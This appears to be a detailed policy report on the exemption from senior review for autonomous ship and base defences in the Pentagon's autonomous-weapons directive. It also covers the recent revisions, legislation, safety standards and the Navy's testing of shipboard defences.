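| Human judgment | The design allows appropriate levels of it | Tests, training and procedures have demonstrated it |
| Time and area | The weapon keeps to the commander's intentions, or else stops or asks for input | No separate check |
| People and objects that are not targets | The design and the plan for using it account for the risk to them | No separate check |
| Failures and tampering | The design minimises them | Safeguards are in place, and someone monitors for changes that could cause failures |
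| Testing | Plans exist | Testers have assessed the weapon in realistic conditions and shown that engineers can quickly correct its behaviour |
| Law | A preliminary legal review is complete | A full legal review is complete |

Weapons that use AI must also comply with the department's ethical principles for AI.

The officials have a lot of discretion because the directive does not define "appropriate levels" of human judgment. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised both the 2012 and 2023 versions for this. A working group drawn from the policy, legal, testing and other offices collects the information for each decision. It can also advise a military service on whether a weapon needs the review, but only if the service asks.

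Exempt systems must still meet most of the directive's standards, including realistic testing, clear controls, trained operators and a legal review. The exemption means that three senior officials outside the military service that wants the weapon don't have to confirm that it meets those standards.

The exemption also removes one check altogether, because the directive mentions risks to non-targets only in its section on senior review. This is arguably the most important item on the review's list for a defence that may have friendly jets and airliners within range. A legal or safety review might cover the same risk, but the directive does not require anyone to ask an exempt system's designers about it specifically.

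It is hard to tell how much protection the senior review adds in practice. According to Breaking Defense, the Pentagon said in 2019 that no weapon had yet needed it. After the 2023 update, DefenseScoop (2023) reported that officials would not discuss which weapons had gone through the review or would. The public therefore has no example of senior officials catching a fault that the ordinary checks had missed.

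### The exemption, clause by clause

The exemption applies to operator-supervised autonomous weapon systems that protect a platform with people aboard, through onboard defence, networked defence or both. The systems must engage materiel targets, in local defence, to intercept attempted time-critical or saturation attacks. A similar exemption covers the defence of bases.

The condition on operator supervision does not specify where the operator must be. The glossary defines an operator only as a person who operates "a platform or weapon system". When a ship's gun defends the ship, the operator is aboard. In networked defence, the operator could be on the firing ship, the protected ship or a third ship that controls the missile in flight. An operator in any of these places might satisfy the definition, as long as they can stop the engagement in time.

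The condition on materiel targets excludes weapons that target people. In his notes on the new version, Scharre, who led the working group that drafted the original directive, gives aircraft, vehicles, rockets and missiles as examples of permitted targets (Scharre (2023), in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*). A crewed fighter therefore counts as a materiel target, as a drone does.

The directive does not define "local", which could mean close to the weapon or close to the platform under attack. For a gun defending its own ship these are the same place, but in networked defence they may be 50 km apart. Grammatically, "local defense" applies to both onboard and networked defence, so a network that protects an entire sea or region should not qualify just because some of the ships in it have crews.

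The attack must be "attempted", which suggests that a missile or drone is already on its way. A strike on a boat or aircraft that might launch one later would fall outside the exemption. The attack can be either time-critical or a saturation attack, so a large swarm of slow drones could qualify even if each took ten minutes to arrive.

The directive does not define "time-critical" in seconds. This is a problem for networked defence, which can increase a crew's decision time against a single fast missile from about 14 seconds to nearly six minutes. A better network can therefore weaken the case for exempting automatic fire against a lone missile from senior review, but it weakens the case much less for a large attack.

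To qualify for the exemption, the protected platform must have people aboard, although the directive sets no minimum number. The weapon itself may not need a crew, because the clause on bases expressly allows a weapon located elsewhere, and the word "networked" implies the same for ships. An uncrewed boat carrying interceptors could therefore probably protect a crewed ship under the exemption.

Uncrewed platforms have a separate exemption, which, as Scharre pointed out, is looser than the one for crewed platforms. An operator must supervise the weapon and its targets must be materiel, but it doesn't have to be used for local defence or against a time-critical or saturation attack.

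### Intended use and the flow chart

All of these conditions concern how the military intends to use the weapon, not what it can do. A missile that can hit an aircraft 100 km away may qualify if its purpose is to protect nearby ships.

A test based on capability would be simpler to check but would exempt very few systems, because most missiles that can defend a ship can also be used to attack. Under a test based on intention, the service that wants the weapon also describes its purpose, so two similar systems could get different reviews because their sponsors described them differently.

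The directive includes a flow chart to help officials decide whether a weapon needs senior review. Its question about crewed platforms leaves out the words "networked" and "local", which appear in the full text. An official who used only the chart might exempt a long-range system that the full text does not exempt. Another might assume that networked defence needs a review because the chart does not mention it. The chart is only an aid, so the full text should take priority, but the difference makes inconsistent decisions more likely.

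### What changed between 2012 and 2023

The Department of Defense's 2012 directive exempted the "onboard defense of manned platforms". The table compares the two versions:

| | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | A human | An operator |
| Targets | Anything except humans | Materiel |
| Defence of crewed platforms | Onboard | Onboard, networked or both |
| Defence of uncrewed platforms by automatic lethal weapons | No exemption | Exempt with operator supervision and materiel targets |
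| Record of why a system is exempt | No specific requirement | Required before development and again before fielding |
| Waiver for urgent need | Could not remove the review's legal check | No such limit |

Scharre considers the change to "materiel" a simplification that doesn't change the substance. The addition of "networked" matters more. "Local" hardly needed a definition in 2012, because the weapon and the people it protected were in the same place.

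The new version's wording changed which weapons need senior review, although the Pentagon presented it as a modest update. Michael Horowitz, the official who briefed reporters on it, said that it "doesn't change the approval requirements" (Breaking Defense, 2023). This is accurate for weapons that need the review, since they still need high-level approval at the same two points.

Scharre noted that the 2012 clause on bases kept the weapon in the same place as the people it defended, so they could shut it down by hand if it malfunctioned. The 2023 version dropped that requirement. He does not mention ships here, but much of his reasoning applies to them, because sailors on a protected ship cannot turn a firing key that is aboard another ship. The firing ship normally has its own crew, however, so the loss of physical control is smaller than for an unattended launcher outside a base.

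The 2012 version also barred semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms from selecting new targets by themselves if their link failed. The 2023 exemption has no specific rule for a networked defence that loses its link. The general requirement to stop or ask for input still applies, but it may not help if the ship's software does not detect that its shared data is out of date.

### Paperwork, commanders and waivers

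Officials must document why a system is exempt. They should do this before formal development and again before fielding. The directive tasks the under secretary for acquisition with adding this requirement to the department's purchasing rules. Scharre compares it to adding a box to a form, which forces programme officials to consider whether a system needs the review. Under the 2012 version, a weapon could pass through the purchasing process without anyone asking whether it needed the review.

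The record is useful only if someone competent checks it. The directive does not require the working group to confirm the decision or the department to publish it. A programme office could therefore misread "local" and fill in the form properly without anyone noticing the mistake.

The heads of the combatant commands, which direct US forces in the field, must not let anyone use or modify an exempt system in a way that falls outside the exemption without specific approval. Using a ship's automatic mode to hunt enemy boats far from any attack, for example, would need senior approval. This rule partly corrects the weakness of a test based on intention, because the limits still apply after the weapon enters service, but it depends on commanders knowing what those limits are.

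The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, and any of the officials who conduct the review may request a waiver. The 2012 version of the directive excluded the legal review from this waiver. The 2023 version dropped that exclusion, but its waiver covers only the senior review, so the services must still conduct their separate legal reviews.

Congress has since required the defence secretary to notify the defence committees within 30 days of any waiver of the review for a weapon that needs it, under the law reproduced in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*. The notice must describe the weapon, explain the reason for the waiver and estimate how long it will last. Oddly, the section requires no notice if an official decides that a weapon is exempt from the review.

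### Three invented cases

In the first case, a destroyer's gun fires automatically at fast, low missiles heading for the ship. A sailor watches and can stop it. The gun meets every condition, and would also have met them in 2012.

Suppose the crew then let the gun fire automatically at small boats. The boats are materiel even with people aboard, so the condition that targets be materiel is still met. The attack may not count as time-critical, though, because a boat at 20 metres a second takes more than three minutes to cover 4 km. If the weapon's designers intended automatic fire only against missiles, the commander should ask whether the exemption still covers the new use.

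In the second case, ship A fires a missile to protect ship C, using radar data from ship B. The threat flies at 900 metres a second and is 40 km from ship C when ship B detects it. Ship A's interceptor averages the same speed and has to fly 25 km to meet the threat 5 km from ship C:

- The threat reaches the meeting point after 39 seconds.
- The interceptor needs 28 seconds to get there, so it must launch within 11 seconds.
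- If the equipment needs six seconds, the crew has five seconds left.

This attack is clearly time-critical, even with the network. The system would probably have needed senior review in 2012, because ship A's missile is not an onboard defence of ship C, but it is probably exempt under the 2023 text. The main doubt is whether the defence is local, since the interception happens close to ship C but far from ship A.

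A system could also meet the supervision condition without giving anyone both the information and the means to stop a mistaken attack. Ship A's crew can press a button to abort the missile, but if their own radar cannot detect the target, they have little basis for deciding to press it. Someone on ship B may be able to tell that the missile is heading for the wrong target but have no way to abort it.

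In the third case, software assigns weapons across ten ships. The answer depends on what it may do:

| What the software may do | Likely result under the 2023 directive |
|---|---|
| Recommend which ship should engage each missile an officer has selected | Exempt as a semi-autonomous system, if it has no autonomous mode |
| Select incoming missiles and fire the ships' weapons, while crews can veto | Probably exempt, if officials regard defence of the group as local |
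| Do the same, and also attack distant aircraft before they launch anything | Needs senior review, or a waiver |

The second row is the most difficult. Each missile fired may defend a nearby ship, but the software's decisions cover an area far larger than any one of those ships could defend alone. An official could assess each ship's defence separately and call it local, or assess the whole system and decide it is not. The directive does not specify which approach to take.

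Connecting existing weapons to such software does not automatically trigger a senior review either. If the original weapon has not passed a senior review, a modified version needs one only if its intended use falls outside the exemptions. A navy could therefore move from the first case to the third through a series of upgrades without any senior review, provided officials judged each upgrade exempt.

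### The case for the exemption

Defending a crewed ship, aircraft or vehicle is a much narrower task than most uses of autonomous weapons. The system waits until something attacks, usually engages it within a limited area and stops when the attack is over. Commanders can set the conditions for engagement in advance. A weapon that searches a city for vehicles would face far more varied surroundings, and its mistakes would be harder to predict.

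Not firing can also be disastrous, as when two missiles killed 37 sailors on USS Stark while its gun was in standby. Senior officials in Washington cannot help a crew in the seconds before a missile hits, and supporters of the exemption can argue that these officials have little to add beforehand if testers and lawyers have already examined the system.

Another argument for the exemption is that navies have used automatic guns for decades with few publicly known wrong firings. But the accident rate is unknown, and the record is mostly of weapons defending their own ship. US forces have also shared radar data for decades, but the firing ship's crew has usually decided whether to fire, so that experience is little evidence about automatic fire based on another ship's data.

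The Pentagon has also begun to emphasise the risks of delay. In a September 2026 memorandum, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to treat delays in approving counter-drone equipment as operational risks (Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). A revised version in November required them to record each delay or refusal as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the Pentagon's counter-drone task force (Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). The memoranda cover other approvals, such as safety reviews and radio frequencies, but the same reasoning could apply to senior review.

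A simple model shows when this argument succeeds. Suppose that a review delays a defence by *D* months, and that the defence would save *L* lives a month on average. The review has a probability *q* of finding a serious fault that other checks missed, and that fault would eventually cost *H* lives. The review saves more lives than it costs if:

*q* × *H* > *D* × *L*

If a review has a 10 per cent chance of finding a fault that would kill 20 people, it saves two lives on average. Suppose it also delays the defence by three months. In a war in which the defence would save one life a month, the delay leads to three deaths, so the review does more harm than good. In peacetime, if the defence would save one life every 20 months, the delay leads to only 0.15 deaths on average, and the review is clearly worthwhile.

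These numbers are invented, but they show that the harm from delay depends heavily on whether there is a war. Officials can deal with that problem by granting a waiver when the need is urgent, and Congress then learns about it. A permanent exemption also applies in peacetime, when there is more time for a review. Reviewers can also reduce the delay by working while engineers are still preparing the weapon.

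### The case against it

Critics can object first that networked defence covers a much larger area. A gun that engages targets within 5 km covers about 79 square kilometres, while interceptors that protect ships up to 50 km away cover about 7,850. With one friendly aircraft for every 1,000 square kilometres, the gun would have 0.08 within reach on average and the interceptors about eight, so an error rate that is acceptable for the gun could be far too high for the network.

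Supporters of the exemption can point out that the network also provides better information and that the defence must still be local. Better information reduces mistakes when it comes from an independent source, but the exemption does not require one. A ship that copies another ship's label for a track qualifies just as easily as a ship that checks the target with a camera. The requirement for local defence would be a stronger safeguard if the directive defined "local defence".

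Treating crewed aircraft as materiel is also a concern, because shooting one down can kill its crew. Patriot missiles killed three aviators in 2003. When USS Gettysburg shot down an aircraft in 2024, the two aviators aboard survived only because they ejected.

The Pentagon could limit the exemption from senior review to automatic fire against uncrewed targets, such as missiles and drones. Senior officials would then still review plans to engage crewed aircraft automatically. However, this would not have protected the British Tornado, which the Patriot's computer had classified as a missile. It would also require a senior review before a ship could defend itself automatically against bombers. A check on how well the system distinguishes aircraft from missiles would address the danger more directly, and the senior review's item on non-targets already covers something similar.

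Critics can also object that the software may be the real weapon, as Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue in the CSIS paper discussed earlier. Under their proposed definition, the group-wide software in the third case above would itself be a weapon system, and officials would have to assess it as a whole.

Bondar and Mande's proposal would not be enough to bring that software before senior reviewers. The exemption covers autonomous weapon systems, so the software could still be exempt even if it were classified as one, provided that operators supervised it and it only defended nearby ships against missiles. The Pentagon would also have to narrow the exemption, which Bondar and Mande do not discuss. They want the United States to start experimenting with autonomy in exercises now, to keep up with Russia, and are not seeking slower approval.

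A narrower exemption could address most of these objections. Onboard defence would stay exempt, but systems that fire automatically on another platform's data, or on orders from group-wide software, would need senior review. The extra work might be modest, because under existing rules one approval can cover later versions unless they differ substantially. The Navy could submit one design for the whole fleet instead of one request per ship.

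The main objection to this compromise is that networks change constantly, so frequent software upgrades could lead to repeated arguments over whether a new version was substantially different. But connecting different software versions has caused faults, so an outside check is most useful at major upgrades. On the evidence available, the exemption is well justified for onboard defence. For networked defence, it is reasonable when a crew approves each shot, which makes the engagement semi-autonomous anyway, but the arguments for it are not convincing for automatic fire.

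### The order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026 President Donald Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), on AI in national security. It gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), it also requires annual reviews to ensure that autonomous weapons respect the chain of command and operational authorities. Previously the Pentagon had to reissue, update or cancel a directive only every ten years.

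The memorandum followed a dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the company had rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. The dispute had little to do with ship guns that follow fixed rules, but the same directive governs those guns and fully autonomous weapons.

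It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline or how a new version would affect the exemption for crewed platforms. The official list of directives still showed the January 2023 version in August, before the deadline had passed. The requirement on operational authorities could affect networked defence, because group-wide software might order a ship to fire without its captain's approval. A revision could resolve this by specifying whose authority the software needs. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* describes the memorandum as an attempt to speed up AI adoption and remove some earlier restrictions, so a revision could equally widen the exemption.

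Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth in June 2026 to warn that a rapid update to the directive could put American and allied forces at risk. He asked what the Pentagon would do to limit the danger if the new rules shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgment. One of his six questions was how the directive would prevent autonomous systems from causing friendly fire (Office of Senator Gallego, 2026). He requested answers by 26 June.

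Responsibility for some of these weapons has also moved. The Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026), a memorandum dated 29 June, created a single manager for uncrewed systems, the software that controls them and defences against them. Those defences could include a counter-drone gun on a crewed vehicle. The manager has no authority over existing major programmes, which probably include the largest ship defence systems.

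The manager sets safety certification standards for these programmes and can halt fielding, but must also deliver the weapons quickly. Concentrating these powers could help if the manager acts promptly on a fault, but it could also create a conflict of interest, because halting a dangerous system would delay the manager's own programme. A useful check against this would be an independent senior review, which exempt defences do not get. The memorandum leaves the under secretary for policy in charge of policy on autonomy and requires the two officials to coordinate on revisions.

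### The 2027 defence bill

Congress may set some rules itself. In the summer of 2026 a Senate committee approved provisions on AI and autonomous weapons for the 2027 defence bill. Senator Mark Kelly added one of them to ensure that people keep authority over the lethal use of force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*).

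The effect on ship defences would depend on what counts as authority. If a person had to approve every shot, crews could no longer use supervised automatic mode where it might kill someone, for example against a crewed aircraft. Current practice could continue if a captain could exercise authority by setting the rules in advance and switching the system on. The phrase "ultimate human responsibility" fits this second reading better, since a captain can be responsible for a weapon without approving each shot.

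The committee's text also provides for an incident repository, a central record of failures that could supply some of the evidence missing from the debate over the exemption, especially if it covered exempt systems and near misses. To calculate an accident rate, analysts would also need to know how much time the systems spent in automatic mode.

The committee's provisions are not yet law. The Washington Sun reported in *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (December 2026) that Congress was still considering additions to the defence bill on 3 December. Both chambers have to agree on the same text before it goes to the president, so they could still change or drop the provisions on autonomous weapons.

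## What legal, safety and test checks remain before fielding?

A weapon exempt from senior review must still pass a legal review, a safety assessment and tests. The Department of Defense directive requires these checks for every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon, regardless of how the military buys it. Lawyers decide whether forces can use the weapon lawfully, safety engineers look for ways it could harm the wrong people, and testers check whether it works in realistic conditions.

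Suppose the Navy wants to put a new missile launcher on a destroyer, one that fires automatically at incoming missiles while a sailor supervises it. Two years later, engineers want to add a camera and a neural network trained to recognise drones. Both versions defend only their own ship, and officials have judged both exempt from senior review.

### The legal review

The directive requires lawyers to consider all applicable domestic and international law, particularly the law of war. The main questions in the Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* are whether a specific rule bans the weapon, whether its intended use is calculated to cause superfluous injury, and whether it is inherently indiscriminate. A weapon is inherently indiscriminate if nobody could use it in a way that distinguishes military targets from civilians.

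The launcher would probably pass legal review easily. No treaty bans shipboard interceptors, and a crew can use one against missiles without endangering civilians. Even a launcher that sometimes mistook airliners for missiles might pass, because a captain could still use it lawfully on an empty sea. Lawyers could recommend conditions, such as no automatic fire near civilian air lanes, but they mainly have to decide whether lawful use is possible and do not have to establish how often the weapon will make mistakes.

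For weapons that need senior review, the directive calls for a preliminary legal review before development and a full one before fielding. For exempt weapons, it requires a legal review of the "intended acquisition, procurement, or modification" but doesn't specify those two stages. Lawyers might therefore finish reviewing an exempt weapon before testers have measured how well the launcher distinguishes a missile from a friendly jet.

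The directive sets no minimum size for a "modification". A neural network that helps to select targets clearly needs legal review, while a new camera bracket hardly does. It would be sensible to review any change that affects what the weapon can attack, how it selects targets or what harm it causes. Frequent retraining makes this rule harder to apply, since each new version of the network is arguably a modification. Lawyers could approve a range of changes in advance and repeat the review if tests showed that a new version behaved differently.

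### How the safety standard rates a hazard

The directive requires engineers to follow Military Standard 882E, the Pentagon's general method for system safety, issued in 2012. They list the ways a system could cause harm, rate each hazard by severity and probability, and reduce the risk as far as practicable. An official must then accept any remaining risk.

The standard has four levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic. A hazard is catastrophic if it could kill someone, permanently and totally disable them, or cause losses of at least $10 million. Automatic fire at a friendly aircraft is catastrophic even if the crew eject safely, as they did after USS Gettysburg's mistake, because a modern fighter costs far more than $10 million.

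The table shows how the standard rates a catastrophic hazard at each level of probability. The percentages come from example figures in the standard's appendix, and the last column lists the official who normally has authority to accept the risk.

| Probability over one system's life | Example range | Risk | Who can accept it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 10% or more | High | The service's acquisition chief |
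| Probable | 1% to 10% | High | The service's acquisition chief |
| Occasional | 0.1% to 1% | High | The service's acquisition chief |
| Remote | 0.0001% to 0.1% | Serious | The executive in charge of a group of programmes |
| Improbable | Below 0.0001% | Medium | The programme manager |

Suppose that 1,000 friendly aircraft come within the launcher's reach over all the time it spends in automatic mode, and that it would fire at one in 200,000 such aircraft. The chance of at least one wrong shot is about 0.5 per cent, so the hazard counts as occasional and the risk as high. If IFF queries and protected air lanes cut the error rate to a tenth, the chance falls to 0.05 per cent, which makes the hazard remote and the risk serious.

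To bring the risk down to medium, the launcher would have to fire wrongly at fewer than one friendly aircraft in a billion. The standard never rates a catastrophic hazard as low risk, however improbable it is. Engineers can only reduce the risk further by eliminating the hazard, for example by removing automatic fire, which would also remove the protection it gives against fast missiles.

A hazard that is remote for one ship may not be remote across the Navy. If 100 ships each had a 0.05 per cent chance of shooting down a friendly aircraft, the chance of at least one doing so would be about 5 per cent.

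Representatives of the weapon's future users must formally agree before an official accepts a serious or high risk. This gives crews a say, but the users and officials all belong to the service that wants the weapon, so the safety process does not replace the outside judgement of senior review.

### How much control the software has

The invented error rate of one in 200,000 is the weakest part of this calculation, because engineers seldom know such a number for software. They can measure how fast metal parts wear out, but a programming mistake may do nothing for years and then cause a wrong shot every time a particular combination of conditions occurs.

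The standard therefore rates software by severity and by how much control it has over dangerous equipment. It uses "autonomous" and "semi-autonomous" differently from the directive. In the directive these terms depend on who selects the target, whereas in the standard they depend on whether anything can step in before an accident. The table gives the work that the standard requires when the possible harm is catastrophic:

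| Standard's category | What the software does | Safety work for a catastrophic hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | Controls the equipment, with no chance for anyone or anything to intervene safely in time | Analysis of requirements, architecture, design and code, plus in-depth safety tests |
| Semi-autonomous | Controls the equipment, but independent safeguards have time to act | The same |
| Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that someone or something else must complete, with independent backups | The same, except for the code analysis |
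| Influential | Provides information for a decision, but no one has to act on it to avoid an accident | Analysis of requirements and architecture, plus in-depth safety tests |
| No safety impact | Has no control over the hazard and provides no safety information | None |

The launcher's automatic mode belongs in one of the first two categories. A sailor with less than six seconds to prevent a launch is a poor safeguard, but an independent device that blocks fire towards a friendly ship might qualify as a safeguard. Both categories require engineers to examine the code itself, so the programme can't cite the supervising sailor as a reason to do less work.

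Approval mode might fall into the third category, because a sailor has to complete the command. That classification would be too lenient if the sailor had nothing to check the software's recommendation against. If engineers do not complete the work for the first two categories, the standard requires them to record the software's contribution to risk as high.

### The Navy's weapon safety board

The Navy's own Weapon System Explosives Safety Review Board also examines weapons and the systems that control them before the Navy uses them at sea. The board grew out of the 1967 fire aboard the aircraft carrier USS Forrestal, which killed 134 people after a rocket fired accidentally on the flight deck.

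Much of its work concerns explosives. Its members examine how a warhead reacts to fire or impact, whether radio energy from a ship's antennas could set off a rocket motor, and how sailors will store and handle the weapon. A specialist panel also examines software that could arm, aim or launch it. For the invented launcher, the panel could look for a fault that sends a launch order without a valid target or ignores a blocked firing sector. Blocked sectors matter as much as correct identification because rounds can hit a friendly ship behind the target, as rounds from a ship's gun did in the El Paso accident of 1989.

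The board is separate from the programme that builds the weapon, so it is more independent than the programme's own engineers. But it is still part of the Navy, and the public rarely sees its findings. The board also cannot prove that a launcher will identify aircraft correctly in a crowded sky, because proving that requires tests.

### Why testers need a ship without a crew

Firing missiles at a crewed ship to test its defences is too dangerous, even with the warheads removed, because the defences might fail and a missile might hit. Wreckage could also hit the ship after a successful interception. If a missile is flying 5 metres above the water at 900 metres a second, its wreckage takes about a second to fall into the sea and could travel most of a kilometre before it does. The Phalanx's bullets are effective only within about 1.5 km, so the pieces could land close to the ship or strike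 it.

Testers can reduce the danger by sending a target past the ship at a safe distance. But the Phalanx engages only objects whose predicted path threatens the ship, so a target that passes at a safe distance may not test the most important decision, which is whether to engage.

DOT&E's *Air Warfare (AW) Ship Self-Defense Enterprise* describes how the Navy combines three kinds of test. The Navy first fires missiles that imitate enemy weapons at an uncrewed ship carrying the combat system under test. It then runs more limited firings with a crewed ship, usually the first of its class. Finally, it uses computers to simulate attacks that would be too expensive or dangerous to stage.

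The aim is to estimate the probability that a ship will destroy or divert every missile in a raid. If it stops each missile independently with probability *p*, its chance of stopping all *n* is:

*P* = *p*ⁿ

A ship that stops 95 per cent of single missiles would stop every missile in a raid of four only 81 per cent of the time. The real figure could be lower, because the ship must use the same radar, launchers and crew against all four. Testers therefore need to study whole raids, and each live test of one uses up several expensive targets.

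The uncrewed ship is the former USS Paul F. Foster, a destroyer that the Navy has operated by remote control since 2006. *Navy Shipbuilding* (2026), a report by GAO, the US government's audit agency, found it in poor condition after nearly 50 years of service. Some of its tanks had holes, and cleaning one tank with low-pressure water made a new hole. Parts of the hull were too degraded to weld, so workers had patched them with composite material. The ship had not been in dry dock since 2012.

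The Navy plans to retire the ship in fiscal year 2029 and has not settled on a replacement. Acquisition officials told GAO that they had no formal requirement for a test ship after that year. The Navy's operational testers and DOT&E disagreed, because crewed ships would still be unsafe for these tests and simulations would still need live data. Five older destroyers were the best candidates to replace the ship, but in October 2024 the Navy secretary ordered the service to keep them in the fleet longer.

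Paying for a test ship has caused disputes before. Defense Daily reported that the deputy defence secretary told the Navy in November 2016 to fund an uncrewed ship with Aegis. The Navy at first complied but later removed all the money.

### What a simulation can and cannot replace

A good simulation can greatly reduce live testing. Navy officials told GAO that one model had cut the number of live tests by at least half, but that it had needed decades of steady funding and extensive data.

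It is hard to show that a simulation resembles reality. Suppose a simulation predicts that a ship will stop 90 per cent of missiles, and the ship stops nine out of ten in live tests. That result does little to confirm the prediction, because it is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 56 to almost 100 per cent. Running the simulation 10,000 times would give a very precise figure for the simulated ship, but it would not narrow the range for the real one.

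Testers learn more from each live shot if they compare the simulation's predictions with when the radar first detected the missile, how far the track was from the true position, when the interceptor launched and how close it came. A simulation that gets all of these right is more credible than one that only predicts the number of hits, but it may still be wrong about conditions that have not been tested with a live missile.

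The targets also have to resemble real weapons. In its fiscal year 2025 annual report, DOT&E wrote that the Navy's supersonic target needed to fly evasive manoeuvres and some of the steep dives that enemy missiles make. It also called for a target that could imitate missiles that accelerate from subsonic to supersonic speed during an attack.

### What the test office has found

The largest gaps concern the Navy's newest aircraft carrier, USS Gerald R. Ford. The Navy first deployed the ship in May 2023, and operational testing that began in 2022 is expected to continue into fiscal year 2027. DOT&E's *CVN 78 Gerald R. Ford-Class Nuclear Aircraft Carrier* reports that unplanned maintenance prevented a series of live missile tests in early 2025, and that the Navy had not rescheduled them. Without these tests, the Navy can't confirm that its simulation of the ship's defences is accurate.

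The Ford's simulation had already lost another source of data when the Navy modified the radar on the Zumwalt class of destroyers. Both classes carried the radar, and the Navy had intended to use ten live-fire events planned for the Zumwalt to check how well the simulation modelled it. The modification made the results unsuitable for that check. In its fiscal year 2024 entry on the Ship Self-Defense System, the software that coordinates the Ford's defences, DOT&E warned that this loss might prevent testers from fully judging the carrier's effectiveness against anti-ship missiles.

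DOT&E also described problems with the Ford's combat system in a classified assessment in April 2022. More than three years later, the Navy was still developing fixes, most of them unfunded. The results of the ship's tests against drones and small boats are classified too.

Older ships also have testing gaps. The Navy had neither conducted nor scheduled eight of the nine events in a 2018 test plan for the version of the Ship Self-Defense System on two classes of amphibious ships. DOT&E's 2025 report has no separate entry for the system, so it does not show whether that has changed. Littoral combat ships, which are smaller vessels for coastal waters, had deployed without any operational test of their defences against anti-ship missiles, according to DOT&E's 2022 account.

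Testing of the Zumwalt destroyers is further along. DOT&E's *DDG 1000 Zumwalt-Class Destroyer* reports that testers finished the simulated raids in May 2025, but that the office did not yet have enough data to judge whether the ships were operationally effective. The office was still working with the Navy on how to use the simulation's results.

Mechanical and electrical problems aboard the Aegis cruiser USS Chosin shortened a test period in March 2025. DOT&E judged one recent Aegis version unsuitable for operations because of low reliability and availability. That rating means the system is too hard to keep working, not that it can't shoot down a missile. The Navy planned to test that version's cybersecurity aboard USS Frank E. Petersen Jr., the destroyer that later fended off scores of Iranian missiles and drones. If the ship was still using that version, its crew got good results despite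 the system's known faults. DOT&E does not expect approval of the simulation for the newest Aegis version until fiscal year 2028.

These findings show that the Navy has often sent ships to sea before testers could say how well the ships' defences would work against a serious attack, not that the defences fail in combat.

### How little a few dozen successes prove

Even a complete set of live tests would leave a lot of uncertainty, because each one is expensive. If a system succeeds in all of *n* independent trials, the highest failure rate still consistent with the result at 95 per cent confidence is:

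*f* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 30 trials this gives 9.5 per cent, or about 10. The table shows other cases and what each failure rate would mean in an attack by four missiles if the defence dealt with each missile independently.

| Trials without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Chance that at least one of four missiles gets through at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 70% |
| 30 | 10% | 33% |
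| 100 | 3% | 11% |
| 300 | 1% | 4% |

Thirty straight successes in trials do not rule out a one-in-three chance that at least one missile in a raid of four would hit the ship. A single failure in the 30 trials would raise the upper limit on the failure rate to about 15 per cent.

The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble combat. Thirty successes against the same slow target in clear weather are very little evidence of how the defence would perform against a fast missile in heavy rain. If testers divide 30 shots among three kinds of missile, they have only ten for each, and the limit for each kind rises to 26 per cent. Pooling the results makes sense only if there is good reason to think the defence works about equally well against all three.

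Testing for mistaken engagements requires far more trials. To show that the launcher fires at fewer than one in 200,000 friendly aircraft, testers would need to expose it to about 600,000 without a wrong shot. No navy could stage that many flights, but a navy could play recorded air traffic through the software with the weapon disconnected. This costs little and tests the software against real aircraft movements. However, peacetime recordings do not include the damaged transponders, jamming and unusual flight paths of a battle.

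Small samples also make it hard to see trends across the Pentagon. DOT&E judged four of 11 systems operationally effective in fiscal year 2025, or 36 per cent, compared with 53 per cent over the previous nine years. The 2025 sample is too small to establish a decline, because four out of 11 is consistent with an underlying rate anywhere from about 11 to 69 per cent. The office also judged testing fully adequate in 16 of 26 evaluations. In the other ten, some or all of the testing fell short. The reasons included inadequate simulations and differences between the equipment tested and what forces would receive.

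### What learned software adds

The original launcher fires at objects that meet written conditions, such as a minimum speed. An engineer can read those conditions and work out whether it will fire at an aircraft just above or below that speed. The neural network that recognises drones instead relies on millions of numbers that a computer adjusted while processing example images, and no engineer can read those numbers and predict how it will classify a new image.

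Unfamiliar conditions are a particular danger. A neural network trained mostly on clear daytime pictures may do well in similar tests but badly in fog, at dusk or against a drone with a new shape. It may also give wrong answers with high confidence. A large test set can hide this problem. If 10,000 test images come from only 20 flights, many are nearly identical, so the test may be closer to 20 independent trials than to 10,000.

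Retraining a network can fix one mistake and create others. Suppose it misidentifies ten objects in a set of 1,000, and engineers retrain it on better data. The new version also misidentifies ten, but different ones. Its accuracy is still 99 per cent, but the crew's knowledge of when to distrust it is out of date. Testers therefore have to repeat the old cases as well as the ones that prompted the change.

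The directive addresses some of these problems. It requires testers to show that AI is robust under the conditions in its design requirements and to look for unanticipated behaviour. They must also confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram the AI with new data. Relevant staff must be able to understand and audit the technology and its data sources, which is much easier with written rules than with a neural network.

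After a system's initial operational tests, testers must check that any further changes haven't weakened critical safety features. They should use automated tools whenever feasible and identify any new "operating state" (a condition the system can be in). If a change alters how the system moves between states, for example from tracking to firing, DOT&E may direct new tests of the whole system. The military must also watch for changes in the system's surroundings that call for more testing, even if the software stays the same.

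If an enemy introduces a new drone, crews will want a retrained network within days, but retesting it with a new series of live firings could take months. Replaying stored data through each version could catch many errors overnight. If a change lets the network influence automatic fire, it would be prudent to keep the new version advisory until testers have also tried it at sea.

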